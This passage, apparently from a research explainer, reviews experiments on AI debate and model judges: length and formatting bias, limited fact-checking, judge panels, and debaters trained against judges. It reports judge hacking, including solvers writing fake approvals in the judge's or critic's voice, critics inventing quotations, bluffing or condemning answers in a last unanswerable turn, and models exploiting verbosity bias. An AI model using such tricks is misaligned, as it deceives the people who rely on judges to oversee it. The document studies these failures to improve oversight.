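A judge that disliked long answers would also have done well on this test, so Soumik added 25 pairs in which the shorter answer was a complete one cut to about 40% of its length. The longer answer in these pairs contained more of what the question asked for, and every judge chose it at least 88% of the time. Claude Sonnet 4 chose it 96% of the time, even though it had slightly preferred shorter answers in the padded pairs.

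These results show why a preference for longer answers isn't always bias. Spelling out a chain of reasoning takes more words than asserting its conclusion, so the judge needs to check what the extra words contribute, as in the deletion test.

Soumik's padded pairs also have a weakness, because an elaboration that adds no facts may still make an answer easier to follow, and a judge could then reasonably prefer it. This padding also differs from a Gish gallop, which adds new claims.

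None of the prompting and voting methods that Soumik tried reduced verbosity bias in every judge. Formatting had a larger effect than length. Four of the five judges strongly preferred an answer with headings and bullet points to the same content in plain prose, with scores from 0.40 to 0.76. Two human annotators preferred the formatted version only 57% of the time. Asking the judge to reason step by step reduced this preference for some models, such as Claude Sonnet 4, whose score fell from 0.68 to 0.49. A debater could exploit such a judge by putting loose claims under headings, without adding more claims.

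Larger and newer judges seem less vulnerable to padding. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) added the same generic, harmless text to answers in a set of deliberately tricky comparisons. Its measure of verbosity bias was 0.547 for Qwen3-1.7B, the smallest of the eight main judges, and about 0.13 for the MiniMax models, which were more accurate. But empty text is the easiest padding to ignore, and a bias of 0.13 is still exploitable. Critics have also produced longer critiques as training went on.

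### Judges who can check only some claims

A small experiment posted online suggests that letting a judge check a few facts can do more harm than letting it check none, even though fact-checking seems an obvious defence against a stream of weak claims. Two copies of Llama 3.3 70B held three debates on each of 106 questions about three invented worlds, with one copy defending a wrong answer. The debaters could read a description of each world, but the judge could only ask another model whether the description supported particular claims.

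| Checks allowed | Wrong side wins, 70B judge | Wrong side wins, 8B judge |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.9% | 18.6% |
| One | 8.8% | 21.4% |
| Two | 9.4% | 26.1% |
| Five | 5.3% | 23.0% |

With 20 checks, the larger judge made no mistakes, but this covered only 39 debates.

In about 80% of its new mistakes, the smaller judge picked a true but irrelevant claim by the dishonest debater, learned that it was true, and concluded that the dishonest side had the better case. A Gish gallop gives a judge many such claims to pick. If six of a debater's ten claims are true but irrelevant, a judge who checks two at random will pick both from those six a third of the time. It will find that both are true but learn nothing about the conclusion.

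About 60% of the larger judge's new mistakes came from wrong or misleading answers by the fact-checking model. In one case, the judge asked whether a government had paid a penalty "without dispute". The description recorded the payment but not whether there was a dispute, and the fact-checker answered "no". An error like this damages a chain of dependent reasoning more than a list of loose claims.

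Better instructions for the fact-checker might prevent many of these mistakes, and so might newer models, since the ones tested are old. The preference for true but irrelevant claims is harder to fix, because neither a fact-check nor a verified quotation shows whether a claim matters.

### When an opponent helps an AI judge

Early results for AI judges depended heavily on what the judge could see. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues found that debate had a smaller advantage over letting the judge answer alone than over consultancy. When the debaters had no text that was hidden from the judge, debate helped little and sometimes made the judge less accurate. The models used as judges are now several generations old.

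Elasky and colleagues tried to find out when debate helps a judge who can see the whole problem and the proposed answer. None of their models was trained in debate. In the three pairings where the critic helped, it raised the judge's score by 7 to 16 percentage points over consultancy, on a measure that gives equal weight to recognising right and wrong answers. Most of the benefit came from catching errors. The judges accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before.

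In these three pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge treated the critic's objections as claims to check. On a programming problem, for example, a critic can name an input that makes the program fail, and the judge can work through the program with that input.

In the other two pairings, the critic was no better than the judge at classifying answers. The judge also checked the answer less often once a critic had joined the debate, by tens of percentage points. It tended to report that the critic disagreed without working out whether the critic was right. Such a judge would be vulnerable to a Gish gallop, because a claim would gain weight just from appearing in the transcript.

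Both conditions failed in the same two pairings, so the experiment can't show which one matters more. The three successful pairings also used the most capable models. This is a promising rule for deciding when to use debate, but it is based on only five pairings and needs testing on other models and on tasks that are harder to verify than programs and logic puzzles.

### People and AI judges on the same questions

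*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, published in October 2026, tested people and AI judges on 100 pairs of statements about science and technology. One statement in each pair was true. In one pair, the true statement was that in the 1970s the United States banned supersonic passenger flights, which limited an existing market, and the false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up on it. Claude Opus 4.5 played both debaters and, in the comparison condition, the consultant.

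The experiment collected 507 human judgments. About half the participants began with a correct belief about the general topic, such as whether supersonic aircraft exist, and half with a false one. The table compares accuracy before and after, for people and for AI judges given no instructions about what to believe.

| Judge and condition | Before | After | Significant change? |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | Yes |
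| People, consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | No |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% | Yes |
| Gemini 3 Flash, debate | 92.9% | 96.0% | No |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, debate | 91.8% | 91.3% | No |
| GPT-4o, debate | 86.4% | 84.9% | No |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% | No |
| Gemma 3 4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% | Yes |

People gained 16 points from debate and nothing from consultancy. This is encouraging, but the consultancy group happened to start ten points higher, so the two groups ended only nine points apart. People who were more confident after the debate were also right more often. Across the debate and discussion groups, 61% of all judgments were correct, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

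All the AI judges in the table except Gemma ended with much higher scores than the people, though the title could suggest that people were the better judges. These AI judges scored higher because they already knew many of the answers, which also left them less to gain. Claude Sonnet 4 also did worse after consultancy, falling from 84.4% to 76.6%, so its problem wasn't specific to debate.

To give the AI judges more to learn, the researchers instructed them to hold either a correct or a false belief about each topic. Debate then raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 50% to 60% and GPT-4o's from 54% to 61%. Claude Sonnet 4's overall accuracy hardly changed, but the accuracy of its copies with false beliefs fell from 13% to 8%. These results are hard to interpret because the researchers told the judges both to answer from the assigned viewpoint and to revise it if the debate gave strong enough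 reasons. A judge that didn't change its answer may have been following the first instruction.

The experiment doesn't test whether a large number of loose claims (a Gish gallop) overwhelms a judge, because its rules left little room for them. Each debater had three turns of at most 100 words and had to follow a coherent line of reasoning that fitted its general position. The human result therefore shows that people can learn from short, orderly debates on unfamiliar subjects, and Gish gallops can't explain the AI judges' mixed results.

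### Panels of judges

If a list of weak claims can fool one judge, a panel might catch the mistake, but only if its members make different mistakes. If five judges are each right 70% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority vote is right 84% of the time. If they tend to fail on the same cases, the vote may be no more accurate than a single judge.

Yang and colleagues measured this by asking the same model to judge each case several times. The correlation between its errors was 0.94 to 0.97 for the Qwen3 models and 0.66 to 0.71 for the MiniMax ones. In the invented example, their formula puts the panel's accuracy at about 70% with a correlation of 0.95, and at 71% with a correlation of 0.68. Five votes from one model are therefore only slightly more accurate than one. Panels of different models also did worse than they would have if their errors were independent, so using several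 companies' models doesn't guarantee independent judgments.

Voting worked much better for people. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* combined individual human judgments into group votes. Debate raised the groups' accuracy from 43.1% to 62.5%, or from 45.8% to 65.3% when votes were weighted by confidence. Discussion after the debate didn't improve accuracy, which was 63.0% before people talked and 62.2% afterwards.

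Discussion could make AI judges less accurate. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 had to reach agreement, their accuracy fell from 49% after the debate to 44% after the discussion. When agreement wasn't required, 25% of judges in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When it was required, 54% of judges in the minority changed theirs. Minority judges who were right gave up their answer more often than minority judges who were wrong corrected theirs (26% against 18% in panels of three that didn't have to agree).

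Panels that mixed different models did better. After discussion, the accuracy of seven-judge mixed panels rose from 58% to 64%, while that of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 51% to 48%. In the mixed panels, judges in the minority changed their minds more often when they were wrong than when they were right. But judges in the mixed panels were also told to adopt different personal backgrounds, so the improvement may not have come from the mix of models. Panels of seven were not significantly more accurate than panels of three under any method tested.

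## What happens when debaters are trained to win

A judge's slight preference for long answers does limited harm as long as the debaters haven't learned to exploit it. Once training rewards them for winning, they can learn to do so on every question.

In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task, and training makes the high-scoring attempts more likely. Researchers call this reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) when the scores come from another model's verdicts. The model learns whatever raises its score, including judge hacking, which means winning by exploiting a judge's systematic errors rather than by being right.

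Suppose that 5% of an untrained debater's texts contain a trick that always fools the judge. Each round of training draws ten texts and reinforces the one the judge likes best. At least one of the ten contains the trick 40% of the time, and with fifty texts this rises to 92%. After many rounds, the debater may use the trick almost every time, even though the judge's error looked rare at the start.

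Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, argues that the problem is structural, because a judge who sees only a proposed answer, without a correct one for comparison, doesn't reliably recognize whether it is right. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, suspect that a model trained strongly against any fixed judge, however intelligent, will find the judge's flaws unless something in the training prevents it. They hope a debate opponent can prevent it.

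### Google DeepMind's training experiment

In *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024), Arnesen, Rein and Michael trained debaters on a reading task and reported that judges became more accurate. Each question came with two fixed answers, so training could improve the debaters' arguments but not their answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether debate training also improves the answers. They used mathematics problems like those in school competitions. Google DeepMind published the paper, which Brown-Cohen and Kenton's post describes, in August. Kenton was also first author of the 2024 study of weak AI judges.

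One model, similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash, wrote out a solution as the solver and argued that the solution was wrong as the critic. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then judged whether the solver's final answer was right, voting eight times on each case. Each role's reward was its share of the votes, so if six votes went to the solver, it received 0.75 and the critic 0.25. Training updated the model in both roles but did not update the judge.

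The judge could solve about two thirds of the problems by itself. The solver started slightly worse than the judge but soon surpassed it, so the set-up resembles a developer using an older model to supervise a newer one. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure results, except in one comparison run, where they rewarded the solver for matching them.

On problems outside the training set, the solver's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with a critic and 72.6% without one. When the solver was trained on an answer key instead, it peaked at 77.3%. Adding the critic therefore closed about 45% of the gap between training on the judge's verdicts alone and training on the answer key.

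A gain of two percentage points is small, and the results after the peak matter more. Without the critic, the judge kept giving the solver higher rewards while its accuracy fell. With the critic, accuracy stayed near its peak. A developer without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they don't know when to stop training.

This is good evidence for one task, but it comes from only four runs with a critic, three without, and one with correct answers. Kenton and colleagues put the probability that debate had the higher peak at 99.87%. They warn that this is too high, because they calculated it as if repeated attempts at the same problem were independent.

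### What the solver and the critic learned

The solver trained without a critic learned to add comments in the voice of the judge or the absent critic, approving its own solution, rather than rely on a Gish gallop. By 30% of the way through training, it did this about 90% of the time. Meanwhile, the judge's written evaluations shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

In one published case, a boss adds nine numbered letters to a secretary's pile in order during the day, and the secretary always types the top one. By lunch, the secretary has typed letter 8. The problem asks how many typing orders are possible for the afternoon. The solver reasoned that any combination of letters 1 to 7 might remain, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possibilities. It assumed that letter 9 would arrive before the secretary typed any of them, and added that "Bob", the critic, could find no flaws. The judge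 went through the same steps and accepted 128. But the secretary may have typed letter 9 before lunch, or it may arrive after some of the others are done, so the right answer is 704.

The solver's argument is a chain of dependent steps, one of which is false. The judge followed the chain and still reached the wrong verdict, as the sceptical view would predict.

When the solver trained against a critic, it didn't develop the same tricks, though it still took shortcuts. The critic learned to point out steps that the solver had skipped or failed to justify, which convinced the judge. It also quibbled about wording, such as whether a problem allowed complex numbers, but this rarely won a majority of the votes. One good critique directly identified the faulty step in fewer than 100 words. The solver's answer required a cubic equation to have three positive roots, and the critic pointed out that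 the equation had only one real root.

The critic was usually instructed to confirm correct solutions. It often conceded early in training but rarely did so later, because it was rewarded only for defeating the solver. Training also overrode a prompt that instructed the solver to give wrong answers. It would probably also override an instruction to argue in well-supported steps if the reward favoured something else.

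Brown-Cohen and Kenton mostly don't mind if the critic lies, because developers would discard it after training and keep only the solver's first answer. They compare the critic to a defence attorney who argues the case regardless of guilt. Tolerating a dishonest critic is reasonable if the solver's answers improve, but it wouldn't reassure someone who had to rely on the debate itself.

### Critiques without a word limit

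Brown-Cohen and Kenton report that in preliminary runs without word limits, the critiques grew much longer, the critic soon won on almost all problems, and the solver's accuracy collapsed. They blame the judge's verbosity bias and think that debate training probably leads to judge hacking unless the rules restrict the debaters.

The team then penalised critiques longer than 50, 100 or 150 words, but did not limit the solution or either side's private reasoning. This stopped the critic from dominating, and the solver's peak accuracy was similar under all three limits. At 150 words, the critic used more bold type and emphatic language and occasionally dominated again, but the solver's accuracy did not fall.

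These runs are the most direct evidence that training can teach a debater to exploit a judge's tendency to favor longer arguments. They don't show that the long critiques were lists of loose claims. Kenton and colleagues reported that the critiques got longer, but not how many claims they contained or whether the claims supported one another.

The limits may also leave a critic too little room to explain a subtle error. Accuracy was similar under all three limits, which suggests that this had little effect here, perhaps because a wrong step in a mathematical solution takes few words to identify. It may take many more words to identify a flaw in a policy argument.

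Even a critic that can recognise an error may struggle to explain it. The critic learned reasonably well when the team trained it to classify solutions as right or wrong, but improved only slowly when they rewarded it for bringing the judge to the correct verdict. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too inconsistent to learn from or too hard to change. Elasky and colleagues likewise found that critics didn't help judges who tended not to check the critics' objections.

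### An extra round and numbered steps

Kenton and colleagues also weakened the judge by turning off its reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than fifty words. The solver then hacked the judge sooner. Adding a critic helped, and letting the solver reply to the critic helped further, so that the solver's accuracy nearly matched its accuracy with the stronger judge and a single critique. In preliminary runs with the stronger judge, the reply made no difference.

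The debates did not become more honest. With the weakened judge, the critic invented quotations and falsely claimed that the solver had misread the problem. The solver replied with accusations and capital letters. But the judge focused more on the mathematics after the reply, so an extra round can help even when both sides behave badly.

A more direct attempt to expose the structure of an argument failed. In a setup without a critic, the team asked the solver to write numbered steps, each with a character limit, so that the judge could check them one at a time. Accuracy peaked lower than with ordinary solutions and then fell faster. The team suspects that the format left the solver less capacity for the mathematics. The solver didn't have to state which earlier steps each step depended on, so the experiment tested formatting more than dependence.

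### Critics that learned spurious objections

Wells and colleagues ran a similar experiment in 2026 with a less reassuring result. As Kenton and colleagues describe it, the solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections. When the solver was allowed to reply, the critic learned to agree with the solution at first and then condemn it in the final message, which the solver could not answer. The judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

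| | Google DeepMind | Wells and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Debaters | Similar to Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-30B-A3B |
| Weaker judge | Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | Llama 3.1 8B |
| Problems | Harder problems, with much left for the model to learn | Easier problems that the model could mostly solve already |
| Private reasoning | No word limit | Up to 768 tokens, roughly 570 words |
| Critique | Up to 50, 100 or 150 words | Up to 768 tokens |

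Kenton and colleagues emphasise the difference in difficulty, and think the easier problems led Wells and colleagues to handicap their debaters by restricting private reasoning. A critic that can do little private reasoning may find it easier to sound certain than to locate a mistake, and if most solutions are correct, there are few mistakes to find.

The judge probably matters too, since Google DeepMind's critic also bluffed once the team weakened its judge. The word limit is another likely cause. Speaking last can't explain the contrast on its own, because the critic also spoke last in Google DeepMind's main experiment. Neither team changed these factors one at a time to match the other's set-up, so the effect of each is unknown.

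### Selecting the best of many attempts

Training runs are expensive, so in 2026 Gould and colleagues at the research group Arcadia Alignment imitated training by generating many attempts and selecting those that did best with the judge. For each problem, Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote 50 solutions, 50 critiques of each solution and 20 rebuttals to each critique. Weaker models judged. The 28 problems covered programming, visual puzzles and formal proofs.

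Selecting solutions by the judge's verdict alone produced programming answers that convinced the judge more often but were less accurate. Adding a critic corrected this. A rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming problems and puzzles but reduced it on the proofs.

The extra rounds also added text, which could have explained the improvement. To test this, the researchers gave solvers without a critic a thinking budget as long as the longest debate. Debate still did better on the programming problems and puzzles, but not on the proofs. This is fairly good evidence that debate helps by more than adding length, at least on the first two.

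Selecting the most effective critiques made no clear difference to accuracy compared with using ordinary ones, though 28 problems are too few to rule out a small benefit. By contrast, Google DeepMind's preliminary runs with a frozen critic did no better than training without a critic. The difference may be that selection can find only tricks the solver already uses occasionally, whereas training can develop new ones that a frozen critic can't answer.

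The experiment also showed how weak claims can backfire. The critics had no private reasoning, so they often announced several flaws and withdrew them before finding a real one. By then the judge doubted the real one too. A trained critic could avoid this by never withdrawing a false claim.

### How much the judge's skill matters

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (October 2026), Wang tested whether the speed and depth of judge hacking depend on the judge's skill or on the skill gap between the judge and the model it supervises. Wang trained two small models on school mathematics in 12 pairings of model and judge, with no opposing debater.

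With a 3-billion-parameter judge, acceptance of the smaller model's answers rose from 57% to 91%, while accuracy fell from 33% to 25%. With a 1-billion-parameter judge, acceptance rose to about 100% and accuracy fell to 2%. A stronger judge accepted one answer in which every step was right except the last, which added 5, 8 and 28 to get 31. No pairing improved accuracy by more than four points.

Judges that were better at telling right answers from wrong ones before training ended up less deeply fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 across the pairings of judge and model. The evidence that skill affects how quickly judges are fooled is weaker. In one comparison planned in advance, the judge that was more skilled relative to its model reached Wang's threshold for a fooled judge after about 26 training steps, while the other took about 90. If relative skill determined the speed, the more skilled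 judge should have taken at least as long as the other.

With only 12 pairings, Wang can't formally separate the two explanations. All but one of the judges were at least as large as the model they supervised, so the experiment is weak evidence about supervising a stronger model. Size was a poor guide to choosing a judge. Among judges with 7 to 8 billion parameters, the share of previously rejected wrong answers that they accepted after training ranged from 37% to 85%.

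### Systematic errors and juries

A judge's errors are more dangerous if a debater can exploit them. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* cites an argument by Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win recursive debates, and that diverse juries might reduce this risk.

Suppose a judge is wrong about 1% of simple claims, and a dishonest debater can steer a recursive debate towards any one of 100 of them. If the errors are random, the debater can't predict them and benefits 1% of the time. If the judge is always wrong about the same claims, there is a 63% chance that the 100 include at least one of those claims, and a debater can learn through training to steer the debate towards it.

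Now suppose there are three judges, each wrong about 1% of claims, and their errors are independent. A majority is wrong about only 0.03% of claims, and the chance that the debater can reach one of those claims falls from 63% to about 3%. If the judges are all wrong about the same claims, the chance stays at 63% no matter how many more judges are added.

Taking eight votes from one judge, as in Google DeepMind's experiment, doesn't remove systematic errors, and the mixed panels that Yang and colleagues tested also shared errors. Voudouris and colleagues argue that average accuracy isn't enough, because a jury has to withstand the worst claims a debater can reach. The existing tests of panels used debaters who were assigned positions and weren't trained against the panel, so juries are still only a proposal for debate training.

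### What fits into 150 words

A word limit doesn't control how many claims a debater makes. For example, 150 words can hold fifteen bare claims of ten words each, or three supported steps of fifty words each.

Suppose each claim or step has an independent 10% chance of impressing the judge more than it should. At least one of the fifteen claims will do so 79% of the time, compared with 27% for the three steps. If a proper answer to a claim or step also takes fifty words, an opponent with the same limit can answer all three steps but only three of the fifteen claims. Unless the judge ignores unsupported claims, training under this limit would favour the list.

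A tighter word limit doesn't help. Fifty words hold five bare claims or one supported step, the same ratio as at 150 words. A list of fifteen claims still works when cut to five, but an argument that needs three steps no longer fits.

Researchers have tested extra rounds, which give the opponent more chances to reply. In this example, the opponent would need four more turns to answer the other twelve claims. But if the debater can add fifteen new claims every turn, the number left unanswered grows by twelve each time. An extra round therefore works best with a rule against new claims. In Google DeepMind's experiment, the solver couldn't change its original answer when it replied, which may have helped keep the exchange focused.

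Limits on the number of claims are still a proposal. If each side may make only three claims, a debater has fifty words for each and a reason to use them to support it. Google DeepMind prompted the critic to give a single decisive error, but penalized only word count and didn't test a limit on claims separately. A limit on claims is also harder to enforce than a word limit, because two people may count the claims in a text differently, as Suttle and Lillis's assistants usually did. Fixed slots for claims would make counting easier, but a debater trained to win could still put several assertions in one slot.

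Letting the opponent choose what the judge examines, as in recursive debate, would remove most of the advantage of making many claims, provided the opponent can find the weak point. Nobody has yet shown that this works in training. In the closest trial, *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou used reinforcement learning to train language models in the prover–estimator protocol, where the prover chooses which subclaim to examine next. They carefully matched the rewards to the theory's assumptions but still report misaligned incentives. This first result is discouraging for one recursive protocol, but it doesn't show whether a version in which the opponent chooses would do better.
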